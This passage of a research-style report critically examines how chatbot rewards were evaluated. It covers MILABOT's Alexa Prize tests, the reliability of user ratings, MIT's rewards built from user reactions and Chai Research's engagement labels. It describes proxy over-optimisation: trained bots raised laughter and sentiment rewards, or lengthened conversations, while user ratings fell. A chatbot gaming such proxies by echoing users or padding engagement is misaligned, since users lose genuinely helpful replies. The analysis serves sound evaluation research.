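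The proxies and user scores seem to match only for Supervised Learned Reward, which had the worst off-policy estimate, simulated return and user score. These results also make it more likely that its reward model had learned mostly noise, since a model that had learned users' real preferences should have produced a better policy than Supervised AMT.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Supervised Learned Reward scored only 0.12 stars below the rule, well within the margin of error, and any policy has a one-in-six chance of coming last by luck. The proxies also greatly exaggerated how bad this policy was. In simulation, its replies were nearly as poor as randomly chosen ones, but users scored it just 0.06 stars below Supervised AMT. Its off-policy estimate of 0.94 is below the lowest score a user could give. These results modestly support using the proxies to reject a bad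 policy before testing it on users, but they don't support using them to rank the better ones.

### How strong was Q-learning AMT's lead?

The team reported that Q-learning AMT scored significantly higher than every other policy in the first experiment, using one-tailed tests at the 95% significance level. A one-tailed test checks only whether one particular policy is better, while a two-tailed test checks for a difference in either direction. The p-values in the table are approximate, calculated from the published averages and margins of error. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two policies were equally good.

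| Rival | Q-learning AMT's lead | One-tailed p | Two-tailed p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evi and Alicebot rule | 0.29 | 0.028 | 0.056 |
| Off-policy REINFORCE | 0.29 | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| Off-policy REINFORCE Learned Reward | 0.31 | 0.023 | 0.046 |
| Supervised AMT | 0.35 | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| Supervised Learned Reward | 0.41 | 0.003 | 0.006 |

All five differences are significant at the 0.05 level in one-tailed tests. In two-tailed tests, Q-learning AMT's lead over the rule is not significant, and its lead over Off-policy REINFORCE is borderline. A one-tailed test would be reasonable if the team had predicted in advance that Q-learning AMT would win. But its offline evaluation had produced three main candidates, Supervised AMT, Off-policy REINFORCE and Q-learning AMT, and the team then used the scores to pick the winner. In the short version of the paper, Serban and colleagues again call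 the results significant without mentioning that the tests were one-tailed.

The claim required all five tests to succeed, so the risk that one succeeded by luck matters less than it usually would. The larger problem is that choosing the highest of six averages also selects for luck, just as best-of-N selects for replies that the proxy overrates. Each policy's average has a standard error of about 0.11 stars, so if all six policies were equally good, the highest average would be about 0.14 stars too high. Q-learning AMT's score was 0.27 stars above the average of the six, and luck could account for about half of that.

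A single test of whether any of the six policies differed gives a p-value of about 0.09, which is suggestive but not significant. However, Q-learning AMT finished 0.29 stars ahead of second place, and six equally good policies would produce a gap that large only about three times in a thousand. This calculation tests for the exact pattern that turned up, so it overstates the evidence, but it still makes it hard to believe that all six policies were equal. Q-learning AMT and Off-policy REINFORCE could both have been somewhat better than the rest, with Q-learning AMT getting luckier in this test. Two equal policies would end up at least 0.29 stars apart about 5% of the time.

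### The two repeat tests

The team went on to compare only these two policies, which gave each of them more users.

| Test (2017) | Scores per policy | Q-learning AMT | Off-policy REINFORCE | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 29 July – 6 August | about 200 | 3.15 | 2.86 | +0.29 ± 0.29 |
| 6–15 August | about 600 | 2.92 | 3.06 | −0.14 ± 0.17 |
| 15–21 August | about 300 | 3.06 | 3.03 | +0.03 ± 0.25 |

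Neither repeat test found a significant difference. If the true difference was the same in all three tests, the best combined estimate is −0.01 stars, with a margin of error of 0.13. Q-learning AMT might be slightly better or slightly worse than Off-policy REINFORCE, but a true lead of 0.29 stars is very unlikely.

The repeat tests didn't include the rule, but they still affect how the learned policies compare with it. If the two learned policies were equally good, Q-learning AMT was probably lucky in the first test and Off-policy REINFORCE unlucky. Combining the data puts both at about 3.0 stars in the first test, roughly 0.15 above the rule, with a margin of error of 0.27. Both policies may well have been better than the rule, but these tests can't confirm it.

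The researchers concluded that the two learned policies were substantially better than all the others, partly because Off-policy REINFORCE scored higher in the second and third tests than the other policies had in the first. But in their own account of the experiments, they warn against such comparisons because the users changed between tests. They had also adjusted the profanity filter and the model that starts new topics before the second test. A fair comparison would have required running the rule again alongside the two learned policies.

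The score of 3.15 also became the headline figure for MILABOT. In the short version, Serban and colleagues compare it with an average of 2.92 for all the teams in the competition's semi-finals. But 3.15 was the highest of ten averages from the team's three experiments, and in the second experiment the same policy scored 2.92, the same as the semi-final average. *Alana* (2017) reports that the rival bot Alana averaged 3.12 over the whole semi-final period, a figure that did not come from picking out its best version afterwards.

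### Figures that differ between versions of the paper

The team published these results several times, and the accounts of the second test conflict. In one, the team reports about 800 scores in total but also that about 600 people scored each policy, which would make 1,200. The short version's figure of 600 per policy is probably right, because individual scores in the first test had a standard deviation of about 1.5 stars, and a margin of error of 0.12, as published, would then require about 600 scores. It also fits the total of about 3,000 scores that Serban and colleagues report in the 2020 journal version: 1,200 in the first test, 1,200 in the second and 600 in the third. The short version's figure of 300 for the whole third test must then be the number per policy.

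An early account, which covers only the first two tests, has the second test ending on 13 August instead of 15 August. In its table, Off-policy REINFORCE scores 3.10 and Q-learning AMT 2.93, and the difference is marked as significant. In the accompanying text, the scores are 3.06 and 2.95, and the difference is described as not significant. In later versions, the scores are 3.06 and 2.92, and the difference is not marked as significant. The 0.17-star lead in the early table was about as large as its margin of error, so small changes in the data were enough to affect whether it counted as significant.

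The user scores from the first test are the same in every version, but the average crowd labels changed. They originally differed slightly between the learned policies, but the later papers give 2.63 for every policy that started as a copy of Supervised AMT, including Supervised Learned Reward. These averages had to be equal because they measure the part of the network that all these policies inherited, so they don't show how well crowdworkers would have rated each policy's own choices.

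The policies also have different names in the later papers. Q-learning AMT becomes "Bottleneck Simulator", and "Q-learning" refers to a different policy that the team never tested on users. According to the journal version, Supervised AMT did worse with users than all the other policies, but its table shows a lower score for Supervised Learned Reward (2.74) than for Supervised AMT (2.80).

### Changing users or chance?

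The researchers thought the results varied because the users changed between tests. The first test took place during the American summer holidays, when more children were probably talking to MILABOT and few users had tried other socialbots. By the second test, some schools had reopened and more users knew what rival bots could do. The team suggested that these older, more experienced users were less tolerant of mistakes. This would hurt Q-learning AMT, which gave riskier, more specific replies, and help the more cautious Off-policy REINFORCE.

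The first test gives some support to parts of this explanation. Q-learning AMT's replies averaged 1.98 noun phrases, compared with 1.45 for Off-policy REINFORCE and 1.05 for the rule. They also shared the most words with what the user had just said. So Q-learning AMT gave more specific replies in live conversations, as it had in simulation.

The researchers also noticed many users in the logs who seemed to be children. Conversations with the top two policies averaged 3.17 stars when MILABOT opened a topic by asking about animals, films or food, and 2.91 when it asked about news or politics. This 0.26 difference is nearly as large as Q-learning AMT's lead over the rule. Children's preferences could explain the difference, but the questions about animals, films or food might also have led to conversations that the bot handled better.

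However, specific replies did not reliably earn higher scores. Supervised AMT's replies had the second-highest number of noun phrases, 1.75, and the second-highest word overlap, but it scored slightly lower than the rule, which had close to the fewest noun phrases and the lowest overlap. Like the proxies, these measures don't rank the remaining policies in the same order as users' scores.

The third test also fits poorly with the explanation based on children and expectations. It took place entirely within the new school year, so Off-policy REINFORCE should have kept its advantage, but Q-learning AMT finished 0.03 stars ahead. The team then suggested other causes. Users might have moved on to topics that Q-learning AMT handled better, many children might still have been using the bot, or people might have grown tired of Off-policy REINFORCE's bland replies. The last suggestion is hard to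 reconcile with the test's design, which excluded anyone who had rated MILABOT before.

Alana's average score rose to 3.3 in the week of 8–15 August, almost the same period as MILABOT's second test. Alana may have improved in the meantime, but neither its scores nor Off-policy REINFORCE's higher score in the second test suggests that users had become harsher in general. The team's explanation therefore works only if the new users were less tolerant of risky replies in particular.

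The researchers' remaining explanation was chance, which accounts for most of what happened. The second and third tests are consistent with each other and with no difference between the policies, so only the first stands out. The three differences vary somewhat more than they usually would if the true difference had stayed the same (p ≈ 0.04), so a real change in users' preferences remains possible. But this calculation includes the result that led the team to declare a winner, which makes the variation look more surprising than it is. To test directly whether users' preferences explain the variation, the team could have compared the two policies separately among children and adults within the same experiment.

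### Longer conversations did not mean higher scores

Off-policy REINFORCE had the longest conversations in the first test, averaging 37.5 utterances by user and bot combined, or almost 19 exchanges. The average for all teams in the semi-finals was 11 exchanges. The researchers took this as evidence that the policy was highly engaging, but its user score was no higher than the rule's. Q-learning AMT had the highest score and the second-shortest conversations, at 30.3 utterances. Across the six policies, the correlation between average length and average score was only about −0.12.

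The researchers suggested that a long conversation might be a bad sign because some users may keep repeating a question in the hope of getting a better answer. About 6.3% of users' remarks to Off-policy REINFORCE were negative, compared with 5.4% for Q-learning AMT. This difference fits the idea but is well within the margin of error.

Length didn't have a simple relationship with satisfaction within each policy either. The team divided the conversations from the first test into four groups by length. From shortest to longest, Q-learning AMT's average scores were 3.46, 2.60, 3.19 and 3.31. Off-policy REINFORCE's were 2.99, 2.72, 2.56 and 3.26. Supervised Learned Reward scored 3.31 in the shortest conversations but 2.90 in the longest. With 200 users per policy, each group averaged only about 50, so differences of 0.2 or 0.3 stars mean little. Still, some users were evidently happy with very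 short conversations, which a reward for length would count as failures.

In both repeat tests, the policy with the longer conversations also had the higher score. This was Off-policy REINFORCE in the second test and Q-learning AMT in the third. But all these differences were small enough to be due to chance, so they don't establish that length and satisfaction are related.

The simulator was better at predicting how long users would talk than how they would score the conversation. It correctly predicted that Off-policy REINFORCE would have the longest conversations and Supervised Learned Reward the shortest. Across the six policies, the correlation between simulated and real lengths was about 0.7, compared with about 0.5 between simulated return and user score. Six policies are too few for either figure to be reliable, but a developer who trusted the simulated lengths would have released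 Off-policy REINFORCE, expecting users to like its long conversations more than the rule's.

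## What an Alexa user score measures

In the MILABOT experiments, every proxy was judged against Alexa users' scores. But one user's score is a rough measure of satisfaction, and the average leaves out everyone who quit without rating. A low correlation between a proxy and these scores can therefore mean that the proxy is poor, the scores are unreliable, or both.

### One optional question at the end

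An Alexa Prize conversation began when someone told an Alexa device "let's chat" or something similar. Amazon connected the user to a randomly chosen bot without revealing which team had built it. At the end, the user could answer an optional rating question: "how much would you like to speak to this socialbot again?" (Fang, 2019, *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot*). Fang worked on Sounding Board, the University of Washington bot that won the 2017 competition.

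The question is about a future conversation, so a user who enjoyed the chat but doesn't want another could honestly give it a 2.

Some users rated conversations that had hardly started. *Athena 2.0* (2021), which describes a later finalist, mentions people who opened the bot by accident, spoke for one turn and still left a rating. *Modeling Performance in Open-Domain Dialogue with PARADISE* (Walker, Harmon and colleagues, 2021) leaves out Athena conversations of fewer than five exchanges, because greeting users and asking their names took about four.

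Scores also bunch at the top of the scale. Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, examined 3,608 ten-turn conversations about films with Gunrock, the winning bot of 2018. Users gave 44% of them a 5 and 22% a 1 or 2, which makes it hard to tell a good conversation from an excellent one. Venkatesh and colleagues noticed a similar loss of detail in five user studies, where people who gave several bots the same score still had a clear order of preference among them.

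### What moves the score besides the replies

Serban and colleagues thought a single misunderstanding at the end could ruin the score of an otherwise excellent conversation. They said the score could also depend on the user's age, mood and expectations, and on whether several people were taking turns with the bot.

The team measured the effect of only one outside influence, speech recognition. The recogniser's confidence correlated weakly with the score (0.05 to 0.09), but few things correlated strongly with it, and most of the conversations the team read contained several recognition errors. Confidence is an imperfect guide to how many words the recogniser got wrong, so the errors themselves may matter more than confidence does.

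The choice of raters and their instructions can shift the average much further. In the first competition, all Alexa users together gave the bots an average of 3.0, while those who had talked to the same bot at least twice gave 2.8. Venkatesh and colleagues also recruited more than 2,000 Alexa users to rate how engaging their conversations were, and this group's average was 2.4. The recruits may have differed from ordinary users in other ways, but the 0.6-star gap between the recruits and all users is twice the lead that Q-learning AMT had over the hand-written rule in its best test.

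### Users who leave without rating

Users left most conversations unrated. *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* (Shalyminov, Dušek and Lemon, 2018) reports that users rated fewer than half of their conversations with Alana in 2017. The share was 43% for Sounding Board, among conversations with at least three user turns, and about 20% for Athena in 2021.

The resulting error in the average depends on two things:

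error = share who don't rate × (raters' average − what the others' average would have been).

If 80% of users don't rate, and they would have given half a star less than those who do, the recorded average is 0.4 stars too high. Collecting more ratings narrows the margin of error but doesn't reduce this bias.

The error can reverse the result of an A/B test if one version drives away more of its unhappy users before they rate, as this invented example with 1,000 users per version shows.

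| | Old version | New version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users who would give a 4 | 500 | 400 |
| Users who would give a 2 | 500 | 600 |
| Share of satisfied users who rate | 40% | 40% |
| Share of dissatisfied users who rate | 40% | 20% |
| Average over all users | 3.00 | 2.80 |
| Average of recorded scores | 3.00 | 3.14 |

The new version appears to be 0.14 stars better when it is really 0.20 stars worse. The only sign of this in the recorded data is that the share of users who rate has fallen from 40% to 28%. A developer can calculate how much the missing scores could change the result, but can't recover them from the recorded ones.

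Researchers usually narrow the sample further by deleting very short conversations. This removes accidental launches, but it also removes people who left quickly because the bot started badly.

### How well researchers could predict the score

Several teams tried to predict a user's score from the conversation. Venkatesh and colleagues used the words spoken, the overlap between remarks and replies, response times and the length of the conversation. They trained a model made of many small decision trees and a neural network that processed the conversation in order. The decision trees did better, but their typical error was 1.34 stars.

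Fang used a linear model that combined the words users and the bot said with labels for what they did at each turn, such as rejecting a topic or asking a question. Walker and colleagues got their best result from DistilBERT, a small language model. In an earlier pilot, they tried only to separate conversations rated 1 or 2 from those rated 5, and barely beat the baseline.

| Study | Rated conversations | Best method | Correlation with user scores |
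| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serban and colleagues | 4,340 | Linear model, 23 features | 0.19 |
| Venkatesh and colleagues | about 60,000, several bots | Decision trees | 0.35 |
| Fang | 68,453 | Linear model | 0.32 |
| Walker and colleagues | 32,235 | DistilBERT | about 0.37 |

The last figure is the square root of the published R² of 0.136, the share of the variation in scores that the model explained. The studies used different bots and data, so small differences between their results mean little. Amazon's model may also have predicted scores better by recognising which bot was talking, since some bots had higher average scores than others.

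MILABOT's predictor clearly had room to improve, but the later results are all close together. Fang also tried decision trees and neural networks that processed the conversation segment by segment. They reached 0.30 to 0.31, no better than the linear model, so more flexible models apparently add little when the transcripts are the same.

In Fang's analysis, features of the user's side of the conversation predicted the score best, with a correlation of 0.32, compared with 0.27 for the bot's side and 0.22 for the content. Combining all three was no better than using the user's side alone. The most informative single measure was the share of turns in which the user went along with the conversation without a negative reaction, which had a correlation of 0.24 with the score.

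This helps evaluate a finished conversation but is less useful for choosing the next reply, because the user hasn't reacted to it yet. Some of the correlation may also come from the user's character. A cheerful person may agree with the bot more often and give higher scores, whatever the bot says.

Fang's results also show how easily a plausible measure can mislead. The number of times a user rejected a topic correlated slightly positively with the score (0.03), because long conversations tend to score higher and also contain more rejections. The share of turns in which the user rejected a topic correlated negatively with the score (−0.10).

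Even users' own praise and complaints correlate only weakly with the scores they give. Walker and colleagues found correlations of 0.07 for compliments and −0.07 for complaints. Shalyminov and colleagues found 0.11 for positive feedback and 0.04 for negative feedback, so in their data users who complained more did not tend to give lower scores.

### Predicting complaints instead

In *Understanding and predicting user dissatisfaction in a neural generative chatbot*, See and Manning (2021) studied Chirpy Cardinal, a Stanford bot that averaged 3.6 stars. They trained a model to predict whether the user's next remark would express dissatisfaction, which included criticising the bot, asking what it meant, changing the subject and asking to stop. Instead of using ratings, they built a classifier from 3,240 hand-labelled remarks and used it to detect dissatisfaction in past conversations, which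 gave them 393,841 examples.

The model's predictions correlated at 0.30 with these automatic labels and at 0.28 with human ones, so errors in the automatic labels weren't the main problem. Dissatisfaction was hard to predict, partly because users often didn't complain about bad replies. In a random sample of 100 turns, an annotator found an error in 53 of the bot's replies, and users complained immediately about only eight of those. Some users kindly corrected the bot, for example by explaining what cleaning a room involves.

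Users also complained about replies that had nothing wrong with them. Some users liked being asked what they were doing that day, but others asked whether the bot was spying on them. Users who were already dissatisfied were more likely to respond offensively, even to a good reply. In 22 of the 100 turns, the user's last remark was unclear, often because of background noise or speech recognition errors, which made it hard for the bot to produce a good reply.

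Across the sample, the model's predictions had almost no correlation with whether the bot had made an error (0.02). They depended more on the conversation so far, especially on whether the user was already unhappy. The model was still somewhat useful for choosing replies. See and Manning had the bot write 20 replies to the same conversation and compared the reply with the lowest predicted dissatisfaction to a random alternative. An expert preferred the model's choice in 46% of cases and the random one in 36%. The user's earlier mood is the same for all 20 replies, so any differences in the predictions come from the replies themselves.

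The correlation across conversations therefore understated the model's ability to choose replies, though it may have overstated that ability in MILABOT's reward model. However, the test shows only that an expert preferred the chosen replies. See and Manning did not test whether users gave higher scores.

The difficulty also arises in text chats with newer bots. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) compares users' messages with their own reports of dissatisfaction and finds that a user's next message only partly reveals dissatisfaction.

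### Users and outsiders on the same conversations

If users' scores are hard to predict, a developer might prefer to have experts rate the transcripts. In *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation*, Finch and Choi (2020) tested how well expert and user ratings agree. They selected 100 conversations from the 2020 competition, 20 for each user score from 1 to 5, and one of the two researchers rated all 100 without having been the user. The expert's ratings averaged 2.42, compared with the users' 3.00, and included only three 5s.

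Cohen's kappa between the expert's and users' scores was 0.13 on the five-point scale and 0.22 with the scores split into low (1–2) and high (3–5). After the split, the expert and the user agreed on about 60 of the 100 conversations, compared with 49 expected by chance. Because the study had only one expert, it is unclear how much of the disagreement came from that person's taste.

Liang and colleagues had two researchers compare pairs of Gunrock conversations and judge which one would make a user more likely to return. The researchers agreed well with each other (kappa 0.83), but they disagreed with the order of the users' scores in about a third of pairs. They disagreed with the users' scores 45% of the time when the scores were one star apart, close to the 50% expected by chance, and 16% of the time when they were four stars apart. Extreme differences in score therefore reflect differences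 that experts can see in the transcript.

The team treated the experts as correct and the users' scores as noisy. They trained a model on the users' scores, then removed the training conversations that made it worse at matching 200 expert comparisons. On a separate set of expert comparisons, its accuracy was 89%, versus 73% for a simpler model without this cleaning.

One rejected conversation had a score of 5, although the bot repeatedly failed to recognise Harry Potter as a film and the user finally said they had to go. The user may have scored it carelessly, or may have liked the bot despite its mistakes. In the second case, the cleaning removed a sincere opinion that experts didn't share. All the reported tests compare the model with experts, so they don't show that it became better at predicting what users think.

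Fang's results offer better evidence that the scores contain noise. Crowdworkers compared segments of different conversations on the same topic and guessed which one the user would have rated higher. The users' actual scores correlated with these guesses at only 0.05, while the predictions of a neural network trained on users' scores correlated at 0.21. A model can agree with the crowdworkers better than its own training data does if it averages out random variation in individual scores. But part of the difference arises because users scored the whole conversation, while the model could score the segment on its own.

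Outsiders match users' ratings much better when the task is clear. In *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019), eight people used Alexa for set goals and rated either each response or the interaction so far. Annotators' ratings of single responses correlated with users' ratings at 0.76. For the interaction so far, the correlation was only 0.36, and the annotators agreed much less with one another. The study was small and covered practical requests, but it suggests that outsiders can often tell whether Alexa did what someone asked, and have more trouble judging how the exchange felt to the user as it went on.

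### A poor proxy or an unreliable score?

A standard formula from statistics separates the two explanations for a weak correlation. Suppose each recorded score equals the user's true satisfaction plus a random error. The *reliability* of the score is the share of its variation that comes from true satisfaction. A reliability of 1 means no error, and 0 means nothing but error. Random errors make the scores vary more without making them vary together with the proxy, so they weaken, or *attenuate*, the correlation:

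observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of proxy × reliability of score).

A reward model always gives the same prediction for the same transcript, so its reliability in this sense is 1. Even a perfect proxy's observed correlation with the user score therefore can't exceed the square root of that score's reliability. The table shows this limit and the true correlations that observed values of 0.19 (MILABOT) and 0.35 (Amazon's predictor) would imply.

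| Reliability of the score | Highest possible observed correlation | True correlation if 0.19 is observed | True correlation if 0.35 is observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.60 | impossible |
| 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.39 |

None of these studies measured directly how reliable the scores are, for example by asking users to rate the same conversation twice. But Fang's correlation of 0.32 would be impossible if the reliability of Sounding Board's scores were below about 0.10. If MILABOT's scores were at least as reliable, its predictor had a true correlation of at most 0.6, so noise could explain much, but not all, of the low measured correlation.

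The formula assumes that the errors are unrelated to the proxy. That assumption fails if a user's good mood raises the score and also makes their remarks more positive. A predictor that uses those remarks will then correlate more strongly with the score without being any better at recognising good replies.

What counts as error in user scores also depends on the developer's goal. Venkatesh and colleagues found low agreement between users and gave the example of a bot that one person finds funny and another finds ignorant. Both scores may be accurate. The difference between them is useful to a developer who wants to adapt the bot to each person, but it is noise to one who wants to know which version is better on average.

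Averaging removes this kind of noise very effectively, so scores that are nearly useless for judging a single conversation can still rank bots well. Suppose the bots' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.2 stars, and individual scores vary around them with a standard deviation of 1.5 stars. A single score then has a reliability of less than 0.02 as a measure of which bot is better, and no proxy for a bot's quality could correlate with it above 0.13. The average of 1,000 scores has a reliability of about 0.95. *Conversational AI* (2018), Amazon's overview of the first competition, reports a correlation of 0.93 between ordinary users' rankings of the bots and those of Amazon employees who had talked to them.

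For the same reason, a proxy can correlate weakly with individual scores and still be good at comparing versions of a chatbot. A proxy with a higher correlation can be worse at this if it mostly detects which users are cheerful. Averaging doesn't help with that, or with the bias from missing ratings.

Correcting a correlation for noise also doesn't mean that training on the proxy will gain more stars. In the best-of-N calculation, the gain depends on the correlation multiplied by the target's standard deviation. If the score's reliability is 0.25, an observed correlation of 0.19 becomes a true correlation of 0.38, but an observed standard deviation of 1.5 stars becomes a true one of 0.75, so the product is still 0.285 stars.

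## Rewards taken from user behaviour: laughter, votes and conversation length

Most Alexa users left without giving a score, but the transcript of every conversation showed how they behaved, including whether they laughed or complained and when they stopped talking. Developers who turn such behaviour into a reward get a label for nearly every reply at almost no cost, and the labels come from users instead of paid outsiders. However, the behaviour is hard to interpret, because people laugh, write long messages and keep chatting for many reasons besides satisfaction.

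### Designing rewards from users' reactions

*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) describes small chatbots that a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained on rewards taken from user behaviour. *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020) extends the work with more data. The team put over 40 chatbots online for people to talk with, and by 2020 it had about 45,000 pairs of a user's message and a bot's reply. Users could also vote a reply up or down by clicking an arrow beside it.

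The researchers computed about 30 possible rewards from these conversations, drawing on psychological research into listening, laughter and rapport. They then trained their chatbots on a weighted sum of eight of them.

| Reward | What raises it | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User sentiment | A positive next message from the user, judged by a model that had learned to predict emojis in tweets | 0.10 |
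| User laughter | Strings such as "ha" and "lol" in the user's next message | 0.10 |
| Word similarity | Words that the reply shares with the user's message | 0.15 |
| Similarity of meaning | A reply close in meaning to the user's message | 0.15 |
| Bot sentiment | A positive reply | 0.10 |
| Bot question | A question word (0.5) and a question mark (0.5) in the reply | 0.10 |
| Less repetition in a reply | Fewer repeated words within the reply | 0.15 |
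| Less repetition in a conversation | Fewer repeated words across the bot's replies | 0.15 |

User sentiment and laughter make up only 20% of the weight. A bot can raise the other six rewards without pleasing users, for example by echoing what they say or ending every reply with a question mark.

To choose among the candidates, the team checked whether each reward was higher for replies with upvotes than for replies with downvotes. User sentiment, user laughter, both kinds of similarity, bot sentiment and both repetition rewards passed this test. Conversation length and specificity (the use of less common words) failed. The paper's appendix does not list the question reward among the successful ones, but the team trained on it anyway. The team compared averages, which can differ even when a reward poorly predicts the vote on any single reply.

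Their length reward also shows how hard it is to divide credit for a conversation's length among its replies. In a conversation of N turns, reply n earned γ^(N−n) × N, where γ is a discount factor. With γ = 0.5, which the team used in training, the ninth reply in a ten-turn conversation earns 5 and the first earns 0.02. The replies just before the user left therefore get most of the credit for how long the user stayed. Chai Research, discussed later in this section, instead counted the last replies as failures.

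### How the KL penalty kept the bots readable

The chatbots wrote their replies word by word from a 20,000-word vocabulary. The team trained them *offline*, on stored conversations only, so they couldn't learn abusive language from live users. Like MILABOT's developers, the team used Q-learning, but estimated future reward for each possible next word instead of each whole reply.

Q-learning works badly offline. At any point in a conversation, the stored data contain only a few of the 20,000 possible next words, so the estimates for the rest are mostly guesses. The highest estimate tends to be the guess that is most wrong. A bot that learned from live conversations would try the word, get a poor reaction and lower its estimate, but an offline bot can't make this correction. Plain Q-learning produced a bot that asked a question at every turn, such as "where did you say to me?", and always used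 the maximum of 30 words or punctuation marks.

The remedy was a KL penalty that kept the bot close to the language model it had started from. For each word, training maximised

reward ÷ c + log(probability under the original model) − log(probability under the new policy).

Multiplying through by c gives the formula from the beginning of this report, with β = c. The researchers set c to 2. Suppose the original model would choose a word once in 1,000 times and the new policy chooses it half the time. The penalty is then log(0.5 ÷ 0.001), or about 6.2, which cancels a reward of 12.4 because the reward is divided by c. The researchers ran each estimate of future reward five times with random parts of the network switched off and kept the lowest result, so that uncertain estimates counted for less.

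With the penalty, the bots wrote plausible sentences and became more polite and cheerful. Even the bots trained only on user laughter became extremely supportive and cheerful. The stored conversations came from bots that were not very funny, so their warm replies had presumably drawn more friendly laughter than their jokes.

### New testers preferred the untrained bot

For the 2020 study, 80 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk talked with the finished bots and rated them from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy. The workers rated their own conversations, which avoids the gap between users' and outsiders' judgements, but they were paid to talk. The table gives the sum of the five ratings, with 95% margins of error. It shows votes and user reactions in standard deviations from the average. The user reactions score combines measures that include sentiment and laughter.

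| Bot | Total rating (5–35) | Votes | User reactions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original language model | 16.03 ± 1.93 | 0.27 | −0.04 |
| Plain Q-learning | 8.70 ± 0.97 | −0.16 | 0.01 |
| KL penalty, Q-learning | 12.18 ± 1.59 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| KL penalty, Ψ-learning | 11.30 ± 1.63 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

(Ψ-learning is a variant of Q-learning that averages over possible next words instead of assuming the best one.)

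The KL penalty clearly helped compared with plain Q-learning, which is the result the researchers emphasise. But users rated the original language model almost four points or more above every trained bot, well outside the margin of error. The bot that drew the best reactions from users, at 0.25, was rated nearly five points below the original model, so training had raised the proxy reward while lowering user ratings.

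In 2019, training a larger starting model had also failed to improve its quality ratings. The 2019 paper reports this in a footnote, but its table leaves out the original model. The appendix of the 2020 paper repeats the table's ratings and adds the original model's score of 18.59, compared with 14.67 for the best bot with the combined reward.

The largest drop was in diversity, from 4.05 to 2.65 or less. The trained bots repeated themselves more than the original model, even though 30% of the reward's weight was for avoiding repetition. One bot told a tester, "so, i'm so excited, and i'm so excited to meet new people." Jaques and colleagues think the bots had too little data and settled on a narrow range of replies that had earned high rewards.

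The team could not have foreseen this from the votes, because users had cast them on replies from the 40 earlier bots, not from a bot trained to pursue friendly reactions at every turn.

The team also trained bots on one reward at a time. In both studies, all of these bots had lower average ratings than the model they started from, though several of the 2020 differences were within the margin of error. The bot trained on conversation length scored 13.57, in the middle of the eight single-reward bots in the 2019 study.

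The researchers concluded from these tests that implicit signals such as sentiment are better rewards than votes, because few people vote. Their results only partly support this. In 2019, the bot trained on user sentiment scored higher than the one trained on votes (15.40 to 13.00). In 2020, the vote-trained bot scored 14.53, slightly more than the bots trained on user sentiment (14.40) and laughter (14.28), but the margins of error were about two points, so the three are indistinguishable.

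### Continue, retry or rate

Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. It could test rewards on far more people than a university could, and on people who had come to the app by choice. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, compared three kinds of label:

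- **Continuation:** a reply is good unless it is among the last K replies of the conversation. With K = 1, this simply records whether the user answered.
- **Retry:** a reply is bad if the user pressed the button that asks for a different one.
- **Stars:** the app asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars, and a reply is good if it got at least a chosen number.

The company trained small reward models to predict these labels from the conversation so far. Its chatbot was GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, which the company had further trained on novels because ordinary dialogue data made it bland. At each turn, the chatbot wrote four replies and sent the one with the highest predicted label. This method, best-of-N with N = 4, left the chatbot itself unchanged.

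In A/B tests, a reward model trained on 12 million continuation labels raised mean conversation length by 51%, compared with 21% for one trained on the same number of retry labels. Each tenfold increase in continuation labels added about 11 percentage points to the gain.

Increasing the number of candidate replies from 4 to 8 lengthened conversations by another 6.9%, and increasing it from 4 to 16 lengthened them by 13.6%. This is close to what the simple best-of-N calculation predicts, since the average highest score rises from 1.03 standard deviations with 4 replies to 1.42 with 8 and 1.77 with 16. On this measure, the company was not yet over-optimising, but it stayed with four candidates because of the cost and the delay. An artificial delay of one second shortened conversations by 3%, which shows that length also depends on things other than what the chatbot writes.

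Star ratings were less useful. Users gave four stars to 84% of the replies they rated, so the ratings did little to distinguish good replies from excellent ones. A reward model that predicted four stars lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, which is within the margin of error. Predicting at least three stars lengthened them by 9.8%, and predicting at least two stars by 8.7%. For keeping people talking, avoiding bad replies seems to have mattered more than seeking out the best ones.

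### Longer chats were not the ones that brought users back

In the most informative test, the company randomly assigned new users to one of three reward models or to none, and measured how many were still using the app on day 30.

| Label the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retry rate | Change in retention at day 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1 ± 4.4% |
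| User doesn't retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7 ± 4.5% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3 ± 4.5% |

Of the three labels, the one that lengthened conversations most raised retention least. Predicting retries barely lengthened conversations but raised retention about twice as much, and the gap between the two retention gains is about double their combined uncertainty. A company can measure conversation length in twelve hours, but if it had chosen its reward that way, it would have picked the label with the smallest effect on retention.

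Irvine and colleagues don't explain this result. One plausible reason is that a retry is a judgment of a particular reply, made while the user is looking at it, whereas a conversation can end because the last reply was dull or because the user had to leave. But the retry rate fell by about the same amount in all three groups, so something else must have caused the difference in retention.

According to the paper's summary, conversations grew by up to 70%, which "translates to" a rise of more than 30% in retention. The thirty-day test doesn't support that link, because the version with the 30% gain in retention had lengthened conversations by only 17%. All these gains are relative, so if 10% of users normally remained after a month, a 30% gain would raise that to 13%.

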